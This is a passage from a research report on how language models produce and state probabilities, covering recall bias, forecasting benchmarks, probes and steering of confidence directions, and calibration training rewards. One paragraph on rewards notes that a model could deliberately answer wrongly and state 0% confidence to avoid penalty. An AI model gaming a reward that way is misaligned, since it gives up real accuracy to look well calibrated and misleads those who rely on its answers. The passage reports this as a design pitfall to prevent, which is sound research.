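where $b$ is the signed bias before the change. If 35 of the 100 events happened, the plain request had a signed bias of about +0.10. Lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would then improve the score by 0.005, a third of the frequency prompt's gain. Raising every forecast by 2.3 points would make the score worse by 0.005, only a sixth of the Bayesian prompt's effect. The harm from the Bayesian prompt is therefore harder to explain away than the small benefit of asking for a frequency.

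### Cases a model can recall

Uneven recall can also affect a base rate that a model takes from memory. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly 13 models recall 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage that led up to the fact and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they could ask where Oasis played its first show, or which band played its first show at that club.

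Gemini 3 Pro had stored most of the rare facts but often failed to recall them. It had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning narrowed that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

If successes were as easy to recall as the popular facts, and failures were as hard to recall as the rare ones, a true base rate of 10% would appear to be 12.9% without reasoning and 11.3% with it. The error is modest, but the gap could be wider for cases too obscure for Wikipedia, such as most failed start-ups.

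Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when it reversed that order. Listing the members of a class may be difficult for a similar reason. An article usually names a company and then reports its bankruptcy, but a model assembling a reference class has to start from "bankruptcy" and recall the company.

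This link between recalling facts and estimating base rates is an inference. No published study seems to have compared the cases a model lists with the full reference class.

The closest evidence comes from the cancer trials. Fezzi gave four models the design of each trial without its name and asked whether they recognised it and how it had ended. All four recalled too many trials as stopped, possibly because stopped trials, like murders, can stand out in training text. Of the trials that Claude Opus 5.5 recalled as stopped, 30% had run to completion, as had 53% of those that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recalled as stopped. A completion rate based on such memories would be too low.

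### Direct forecasts by recent models

The four models also underestimated completion when they stated a probability for each of the 675 later trials, of which 75.4% ran to completion.

| Model | Average forecast | Signed bias | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −0.096 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −0.040 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −0.060 | 0.083 | 0.130 |
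| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −0.081 | 0.219 | 0.223 |

Claude's ECE is the same size as its signed bias, so its forecasts were too low in nearly every group. DeepSeek's ECE is much larger than its signed bias because its main error was making forecasts that were far too extreme. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored worse than a constant forecast of 75.4% would have.

When Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials, DeepSeek's answer jumped between 0 and 100 on 21% of them. Its stated probability behaved much like a single sampled "Yes" or "No", so averaging several answers might better reflect its uncertainty. Fezzi also fitted a fixed formula on each half of the trials and applied it to the other half, which improved DeepSeek's Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148.

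The models had some information about the outcomes they were forecasting. Every trial had reached its main endpoint before Claude's training data ended, and the models could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials from the designs alone. The prompt also included the number of patients enrolled, which tends to be low if a trial stopped early. Without the enrollment number, Claude's AUROC was 0.90 on these trials, but only 0.72 on 136 others whose final status first appeared in December 2025 or later. The low forecasts may therefore come partly from false memories that trials had stopped, and don't necessarily show that the models are pessimistic about new trials.

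In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models from late 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A constant forecast equal to the actual share of "Yes" outcomes scored about 0.216. The models beat it by only 0.024 to 0.033, although it relied on a share that nobody knew in advance. Three of the four models have listed training cut-offs after June 2025, so they may have seen some of the outcomes, but the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score.

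The models in this study, which included two versions of Qwen, also tended to do badly on the same questions. The average correlation between their squared errors was 0.42 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on later ones. The models may make similar estimates, but some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely outcome gives every sensible forecaster a large error.

Giving models new information has improved their forecasts more consistently than rewording the prompt. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast 230 past Polymarket events at several dates in each event's life. The models could search and read news published up to each date and run code, for example to estimate a base rate. These tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. With the tools, the average score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606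 in the last third, while forecasts without them did not improve. These scores are not comparable with those cited earlier in this report, because most of the questions had more than two possible outcomes. The best model scored 0.546, worse than the betting market's 0.498.

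## Whether one internal estimate lies behind the different outputs

Two routes can produce the same errors without sharing an internal estimate, as the correlated errors on survey questions showed. Comparing outputs therefore can't establish whether such an estimate exists. With open models, researchers can also examine the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They have mostly looked for an internal estimate of whether a factual answer is right.

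### Reading a quantity from a network

A network processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations, which later layers use. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$\hat{y} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + b$$

Here the $h$s are activations. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on questions for which they know the quantity, such as how often the model answers correctly, and then test the probe on new questions. The probe's $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the quantity that its predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

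The weights define the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If a network had only two activations, and the first predicted correctness while the second predicted stated confidence, the two directions would be perpendicular. Raising the second activation would then raise the predicted confidence without changing the predicted correctness.

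A successful probe shows only a correlation, so researchers test for a cause by changing the activations while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activations. Patching replaces them with activations from another run, such as one in which the model was less confident. If the stated number then changes, and similar changes elsewhere have no effect, the activations they changed can influence the number.

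### Separate directions for correctness and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for both quantities in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. One prompt asked the model to solve a problem, and they ran it 50 times to measure the share of correct answers. Another asked the model how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try solving it. They read the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

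In the base version of Qwen, the best probes predicted the share of correct answers with an $R^2$ of 0.55 and stated confidence with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The directions of the two kinds of probe had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains a good estimate of its chance of success but does not use it when stating its confidence. The share of correct answers in 50 runs is closely related to a sampled frequency, so the result also suggests that stated and sampled probabilities depend on partly different quantities.

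The low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the two probes used activations from different prompts. A further check by Miao and Ungar gives much better evidence that correctness and stated confidence are represented separately. It used matched activations and found ten directions that predicted correctness and ten that predicted stated confidence. After they removed the ten correctness directions, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its $R^2$. The correctness directions alone explained at most 6% of the variation in stated confidence.

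Another way of finding the directions gave less consistent results. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low-confidence questions from those for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when the prompt also asked for a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, that prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything, so written reasoning cannot be the cause.

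Steering showed that the confidence direction affects the output. Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 45%, and steering lowered it to 18% one way and raised it to 86% the other. Miao and Ungar report no matching experiment on the correctness direction. They did build a system in which a program reads the correctness probe and steers the stated confidence to match it, which cut Llama's ECE from 0.149 to 0.037. This confirms that the activations contain useful information, but it was the program that linked the probe's estimate to the output, and it could have reported that estimate without steering the model.

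### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced how two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen and Llama families, come to state high confidence in wrong answers. Each model answered a factual question, and a second prompt asked for its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced the wrong answer with the right one and left everything else unchanged. To measure the effect, they took the model's average score for six high numbers (70 to 99) minus its average score for six low ones (0 to 30).

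The researchers focused on questions where inserting the right answer sharply lowered the model's confidence, whereas a good judge would become more confident. They used the differences in activations to estimate how much each connection between the network's components contributed. In Qwen, cutting 3,000 of about 528,000 connections removed 75% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the ten most important components were the same on all three question sets.

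A control experiment tried other replacements. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and Qwen had answered "architect". The averages below are for all the questions in the control.

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, worded differently | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
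| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

Every replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount, so these components seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. But on questions where inserting the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were completely different. A single stated number can therefore combine a bias toward the model's own answer with a separate response to whether the answer is right.

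Steering the ten components reduced Llama's ECE on one question set from 0.570 to 0.020. Milder steering gave a worse ECE, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. The stronger steering must have made the numbers less informative about which answers were right, though it brought their average closer to the accuracy. A simple formula fitted to graded answers reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the network. Much of this overconfidence is therefore a fixed distortion, which is weak evidence about the quality of any underlying estimate.

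### When the estimate forms

A language model might form an estimate of its confidence only when asked for one. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this possibility in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly with the open model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so those at the line break cannot reflect the request. If the model forms its confidence only on request, steering (altering the activations) at the line break should not affect the confidence it reports.

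Steering at the line break raised and lowered stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the line-break activations for a high-confidence answer with those for a low-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they prevented the model from drawing directly on the question and answer at the position where it writes its confidence. This made no more difference than a control did.

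These experiments are good evidence that the network evaluates its answer early and retrieves the result later. However, the prompt began by mentioning an answer the model had given before, which may have suggested that a rating would follow. Other pathways also seem to contribute, because with a shorter prompt, blocking the link back to the line break changed the first token of the stated confidence in only about 21% of trials.

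The stored evaluation contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, had no effect on confidence. This supports the second-order account, in which the network evaluates its answer separately. In Cacioli's smaller models, token probabilities explained almost none of the variation in stated confidence, but there was little variation to explain because stated confidence was saturated.

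### Training the model to report what it contains

If the network contains a usable signal that rarely reaches the output, training should improve stated confidence without changing much else. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama 3 8B to reason, answer and then state a probability $p$ that its answer was right. The reward was $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $c$, the average reward is

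$$c(2p - p^2) - (1-c)p^2 = 2cp - p^2$$

which is highest when $p = c$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

Training cut the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Average stated confidence fell from 87% to 40%. That drop alone would have improved the ECE, but the stated confidences also became more informative. Their correlation with the share of repeated attempts that succeeded rose from 0.18 to 0.52. Lowering every number by the same amount would not have changed that correlation.

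Guo and colleagues argue that a weak signal existed before training and that training made the last layers better at putting it into words. At the point where the model writes its confidence, the overall pattern of activations was nearly the same before and after training. The clearest change was in the late layers, which now steered the model towards low numbers for many wrong answers. Both findings fit this explanation, but comparing overall patterns can miss a small new signal.

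The network probably computes the confidence number somewhere other than the position where it appears. Replacing the activations at the confidence digit changed the output very little, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning changed it more. Guo and colleagues treat this as suggestive because each replacement affected only one token.

Other evidence also points to a poor readout. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the spread of a model's token probabilities in a single answer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence does. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by steering along Miao and Ungar's correctness direction before and after training like Guo's. If training improves the readout of an existing signal, steering should change stated confidence more afterwards.

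### What a probe leaves open

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. In Gemma, probes could predict both confidence and correctness from activations at positions where steering had no effect.

The probe may also be doing the estimating itself. Since researchers fit it to known results, it could learn that the model gets geometry problems wrong more often than arithmetic ones, and combine several such cues that the network never combines. An $R^2$ of 0.55 would then show only that difficulty can be predicted from the question, not that the model contains an estimate of it. Researchers could check this by testing whether a separate program predicts the model's accuracy equally well from the text of the question.

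Interventions provide stronger evidence, but a large enough one can create activations that no ordinary text would produce. The model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this and found that their changes to the activations were within the usual variation between questions.

### Sixteen prompts and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden numerical estimate per case could account for a model's answers to 16 prompts, without looking inside the network. Their 1,500 cases were patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and social science experiments with results to predict. Some prompts asked for a probability, as a number or on a verbal scale, while others asked for a decision, such as whether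 to test the patient or take a bet at given odds.

If $z$ is the hidden degree of belief, their formula for a yes-or-no decision in response to prompt $j$ is

$$\text{log-odds of yes} = a_j + b_j \times \text{log-odds of } z$$

The constants $a_j$ and $b_j$ give each prompt its own fixed distortion, while $z$ is the same for all 16 prompts. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from a model's answers to some prompts and used it to predict its answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of their variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no detectable improvement, and stated probabilities measured $z$ relatively well.

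This is the strongest evidence that a capable model's different answers reflect one estimate. It suggests that a fixed formula could remove much of the difference between answers to different prompts. The prompts did not include reference-class instructions or prescribed calculations, so the result may not extend to every way of reaching a probability. It also doesn't show that the network stores the estimate anywhere, because the network could work out the same number afresh from the same information for each prompt.

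Smolin and Wilder also measured estimates separately at different points in the models' reasoning. The estimates changed substantially as the reasoning went on. A model's direct answer can therefore differ from the one it reaches after a long calculation, even if its answers are consistent at any one moment.

### Whether a model has credences

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that the usual measurements could be misleading even if credences exist:

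- A stated probability is one random draw from the several numbers that the model might have written.
- A sampled frequency depends on the temperature and on rules for discarding unlikely tokens, which the user chooses, whereas a credence should belong to the model.
- A token probability applies to a piece of text, while a credence applies to a claim.

Probes don't settle whether one internal estimate lies behind a model's different outputs. If a model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could predict the truth from those desires. A network might also represent claims as true or false without representing degrees of confidence.

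The randomness of a single stated number is the weakest of these objections. People's reports vary too, and Keeling and Street accept that many repeated reports could reveal a credence that one report misses. They also accept that sampling at temperature 1, with no tokens discarded, avoids the distortions that users introduce. They still worry that nobody has explained why a credence should show up in the counts. GPT-4o gave the same result in all 200 draws from 70:30 odds, which supports that worry because the count was wrong even though the model could state the odds.

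The best reply comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it holds those beliefs and acts rationally. By this standard, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the most capable models have credences about patients and games, but much weaker evidence that less capable models do. Wording and temperature then matter less, because they distort how a model expresses a credence without casting doubt on whether it has one.

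Keeling and Street would probably find this reply too thin. They argue that researchers attribute credences to explain how a model works, and that a number that only summarises behaviour has no causal role. Kumaran's experiments provide some evidence of a causal role, since moving a graded internal state from one answer to another changed the stated confidence. To count as a credence in the fuller sense, the state should also affect other behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues cite separate work in which steering changed whether a model declined to answer when its confidence was low. Extending that experiment to bets, sampled answers and step-by-step estimates would test directly whether the routes share an estimate, because changing a shared state should change all of them together.

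## Training a model to choose its route

Training can make a model's stated probabilities more accurate, as Guo and colleagues showed with Llama 3 8B. A more ambitious aim is to train a model to pick the best route for each question, such as calculating when the prompt supplies the numbers and recalling similar cases when it doesn't. In theory, one reward can teach both skills, but a model will learn to choose a route much more slowly than to report an honest probability.

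### A reward for honest probabilities

Suppose a model reads a question $x$, picks a route $r$ and reports a probability $p$. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model then receives the reward

$$R = -(p-y)^2 - c_r$$

where $c_r$ is the cost of the route, such as the computing time it takes. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the average reward is

$$\begin{aligned}
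E[R] &= -q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 - c_r \\
&= -p^2 + 2pq - q - c_r \\
&= -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q) - c_r
\end{aligned}$$

Only the first term in the last line depends on $p$, and it is highest when $p = q$. The model therefore does best by reporting the true chance, or its best estimate of it. The penalty doesn't affect this because it depends only on the route.

The last line also shows when a route that uses more computation is worth taking. In the Clermont-Ferrand example, the model stated 35% and calculated 16%. If the true chance of a warmer day is 20%, the squared distance from it is 0.0225 for the stated figure and 0.0016 for the calculated one. Calculating is the better choice if the penalty for the extra computation is less than the difference, about 0.021.

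When a model states the probability that its own answer is right, it can influence the outcome. It could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents this by adding one point for a right answer, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). This gives the same reward that Guo and colleagues used. A model that is right with probability $q$ and reports $q$ as its confidence earns $q^2$ on average, so it always gains by answering more accurately.

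### Slow feedback about routes

After a forecast, the trainer knows whether the event happened, but not what probability the model would have reported by another route. Even with both probabilities, one outcome is weak evidence about which route is better. The calculated 16% scores better than the stated 35% by 0.097 if 15 December turns out no warmer, and worse by 0.283 if it turns out warmer. Calculating scores better by 0.021 on average, but stating scores better one time in five.

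Suppose a trainer had many questions exactly like this one and wanted the average difference to be twice its standard error. The trainer would need about 210 questions if the model answered each one by both routes. If the model used only one route per question, the trainer would need about 810 questions for each route, or 1,620 in total. Running every route on every training question therefore takes more computing time per question but requires far fewer outcomes.

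A further problem is that early success can fix one route for everything. In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers each question several times, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Wang and colleagues analysed this process for a model choosing between confidence values, but the same formula applies to any set of options, including routes. If the model picks option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, training changes the option's underlying score in proportion to

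$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $u_i$ is the option's average reward and $\bar{u}$ is the average over all the model's choices. Suppose calculating earns 0.02 more than stating. If the model picks each route half the time, the push towards calculating is 0.005. If it calculates only 1% of the time, the push is 0.0002, about 25 times weaker. A model that happens to do well by stating its first few forecasts could therefore settle on stating. Because one network answers every question, the habit could also spread to subjects where another route works better.

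No published study seems to have trained a model to choose among stating, sampling, recalling similar cases and calculating. The closest research trains or tests parts of that skill.

### Confidence habits that outlast training

Wang and colleagues found this kind of narrow habit in three small open models, which gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%. After they trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics problems with the RLCR reward, it still used only a few high values. It was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

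Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model examples of many confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. The untrained model answers each question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, Wang and colleagues sampled the examples so that every target appeared equally often. They trained the model on the reasoning from right answers only, but on the confidence targets from all answers.

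| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved the results of four other reinforcement learning methods, without making the answers less accurate on average. Used alone, it made the model worse at ranking its answers outside mathematics, so its examples could not replace reinforcement learning. RLCR improved calibration and ranking even without CalibSFT, which suggests that a narrow habit limits learning but doesn't prevent it.

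Training on fixed examples can fail for a similar reason. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a preregistered attempt to train a model to state a confidence based on the results of repeated sampling. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Under the plan, training used only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers, but this left almost no examples of low confidence. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

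A second attempt, which was not preregistered, trained the model on all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the model had learned something about which answers were right. But it nearly always gave either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% and on 77.1% of those it gave 95%. Both groups were off by more than 17 points, but in opposite directions, so the signed bias was close to zero. Accuracy was still about 7.5 points below its starting level.

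The targets in this experiment depended on how many samples were right, which requires an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that agreement among samples can teach a model confidence. When a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its samples agreed perfectly but its target was 5%. Training on agreement alone would have taught the model to be confident in such mistakes. The failure is still a useful warning for training a model to choose routes, because the model can't learn when to do something else if stating is the right choice in every example.

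### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model has to choose a route before seeing its result, so it needs to estimate in advance how well the route will work. *CALIBER* trains a model to state a similar estimate, its confidence before reasoning. The training target for this confidence is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed. The model also states its confidence after answering, and the target then is whether that answer is right.

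On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.028 for its late confidence, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.022 and 0.023. The single-confidence method that scored 0.023 gave its confidence only before reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.508, so it was giving almost the same number to every question. These results slightly favour every method, because the same problems were used to choose which version of each model to test.

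Another experiment swapped the two targets. On the mathematics problems, this made the larger model's ECE much worse (0.087) but slightly improved the smaller model's (0.024). On three other question sets, the original targets gave both models a lower ECE, often by a wide margin. Calibration therefore seems to generalise better when the target matches the information available to the model at that point.

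The early number was harder to train. When all the rewards applied from the start, it collapsed to a few values and never recovered. A model's early estimates for a question differed little between attempts, so their rewards were nearly identical, and the larger differences in the other rewards dominated the training. Training the early number alone first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 training steps and 100 of the larger model's, solved this. A reward for choosing routes could need a similar separate stage, because the difference between two routes will often be much smaller than the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

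The reported calibration figures for CALIBER are all for the late estimate. On the other question sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points between the early and late estimates when its answer was right, and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it was wrong. Reasoning therefore added a little information.

### Better probabilities without better decisions

Choosing a route is a decision, and a model can improve its probabilities without making better decisions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on tasks where they could calculate both the true probability and the best action. In one task, the model read a description of the weather and either estimated the chance of significant hail or decided whether to issue a warning. Another used patients' clinical notes, and a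 third used tables of data.

The best decision depends on the costs. If a false alarm costs 2 and a missed hailstorm costs 8, warning has the lower expected cost whenever $2(1-p) < 8p$, which means that $p$ is above 20%. Sun and colleagues divided the avoidable cost of a decision into two parts:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{belief loss} + \text{remainder}$$

The belief loss is what the model would lose by acting on its stated probability. Suppose the true chance of hail is 30% and the model states 15%. If it acted on that number, it would issue no warning, at an expected cost of 2.4. A warning would cost 1.4, so the belief loss is 1.0. If the model issues a warning anyway, its total loss is zero and the remainder is −1.0.

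The next table shows how each kind of training changed the losses (lower is better) when the model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations. Sun and colleagues divided each loss by the loss from the worst possible mistake.

| What the reward covered | Hail: belief loss | Hail: total loss | Patients: belief loss | Patients: total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.079 | −0.025 |
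| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.035 | −0.180 |
| Both, in separate examples | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.069 | −0.153 |
| A probability, then a decision that follows from it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.076 | −0.042 |

Training on probabilities made the model state them more accurately but barely improved its decisions, while training on decisions mainly improved the decisions. The pattern was weaker with tables of data, where training on probabilities cut the belief loss by 0.045 and the total loss by 0.031. The last method in the table worked well only when the model could see its stated probability while deciding. In that format, it reduced the total loss by 0.122 for hail and 0.114 for patients.

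These results are evidence against the idea that all of a small model's outputs come from a single estimate. If its stated probability and its decision both depended on one stored number, correcting that number should have improved both. Training may instead have changed only how the model writes probabilities. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden number predicted capable models' answers well and weaker models' answers poorly. Sun and colleagues also tested larger models without training them. On the hardest tables, GPT-5.5's total loss without reasoning was 0.034, and the remainder made up more than half of it. With reasoning, the total fell to 0.021 and the remainder to 0.005.

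This suggests that when a model chooses its route, training should reward that choice as well as accurate numbers from each route. Training should also use the same format as the final application.

### Choosing when to reason

Some systems already choose between two routes for each question, answering directly or reasoning first. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this that needs no training. The model answers directly, a program measures its confidence in that answer, and the model reasons only if the confidence is below a threshold. The test used about 10,000 questions from seven sets, on topics including common sense, science and mathematics.

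They compared four measures of confidence: a stated number, the token probability of "True" when the model judged its answer, the average token probability of the answer, and the gap between the two most likely options. They used 10% of the questions to find the threshold that saved the most tokens while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning. These are the results for the measure that saved the most reasoning in each model:

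| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, never reasoning | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy, best confidence measure | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Share of questions with reasoning | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Accuracy, perfect knowledge of wrong direct answers | 85.0% | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Share of questions with reasoning | 46% | 32% | 42% |

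Confidence was a useful guide to when the two larger models should reason. GPT-OSS-20B reached 79.1% accuracy by reasoning on 68% of the questions, compared with about 72% if those questions had been chosen at random. The best measure for GPT-OSS-20B was the gap between the top two options, while for both Qwen models it was the probability of "True". Stated confidence was almost useless in all three models, because protecting accuracy meant sending at least 98.9% of questions to reasoning.

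Most of the remaining errors were cases of unnecessary reasoning. Qwen3-8B reasoned when its direct answer was already right on 51% of the questions, and failed to reason when it would have helped on only 1%. Savings in reasoning were largest on questions of common sense and general knowledge. They were small on grade-school mathematics problems, where direct answers were so often wrong that the model could skip little reasoning.

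The results for perfect knowledge suggest that choosing the route better could raise accuracy as well as save tokens, since reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. However, some of that gain comes from luck, which no real system could exploit. If two independent attempts are each right 60% of the time, a chooser with perfect knowledge would be right 84% of the time, even when neither method is better.

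According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, other researchers have used reinforcement learning or trained classifiers to decide when a model should reason. These systems aim to get more answers right with fewer tokens. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning often makes an answer more accurate but its token probability less informative. A system that learns when reasoning improves answers could therefore still choose a poor route for producing probabilities.

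### Combining estimates instead of choosing one

A system can also run several routes and combine the results. If the true probability is 40% and two routes give 30% and 50%, their average is correct, while either route alone is off by ten percentage points. If the routes instead give 50% and 54%, their average is 52%, which is less accurate than the better route's 50%.

As the survey estimates showed, averaging helps less when the two routes' errors are correlated. So does choosing. If the errors follow a bell curve, are equally large on average, have no overall bias and have a correlation of $\rho$, always choosing whichever estimate is closer to the truth multiplies the mean squared error of a single route by

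$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

The next table compares unrelated errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.84, the figure from Bang and colleagues' survey questions. The last row assumes that the chooser is equally likely to be wrong whether the two errors are large or small.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of one route | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.50 | 0.92 |
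| Squared error of a perfect choice | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| How often a chooser must be right to match the average | 89% | 62% |

When the two routes' errors are unrelated, a model must choose the more accurate route very reliably to beat a simple average. When the errors are mostly shared, averaging helps little, and a model that chooses fairly well could do better. Choosing can also take less computation, because averaging always requires running both routes. But it depends on finding clues that predict which route will be more accurate. Gong and colleagues found such clues for stated population percentages but not for simulated respondents.

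In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) trained simple classifiers to combine several signals into one probability that an answer is right. The signals included the model's confidence when asked about its answer, the variety among 20 further samples, and how many of 20 similar questions the model had answered correctly. The table below gives AUROCs for GPT-4.1, with the sampling column showing the best result from three measures of variety.

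| Questions | Stated confidence | Variety among samples | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| Google searches | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| Science exams | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

Stated confidence was much better at ranking answers to science exam questions, and sampling was much better on SimpleQA, so a system that learned only to recognise the type of question could gain a lot by choosing between them. The combination did better still on all four sets. Its advantage was greatest on the Google searches, where the two measures were about equally good. One would expect this if they made partly different mistakes, but Mbacke and colleagues did not measure how closely the mistakes were related, and part of the gain came from the model's record on similar questions. On the Google searches, that record and stated confidence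 together reached 0.735 without any sampling.

Combining also improved calibration. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.325. A fixed formula reduced the error to 0.183, and the combination reduced it to 0.040. The main drawback is that each classifier needs graded answers to questions like those it will be used on.

### Forecasting agents trained on outcomes

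A forecasting agent with tools for searching news and running code has more freedom to choose its route. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent, AlphaBet, with rewards based on the Brier score. They started from the open model GLM-4.5-Air and used 1,028 Polymarket events. The agent forecast most of these events at several dates, each time using only news published by then.

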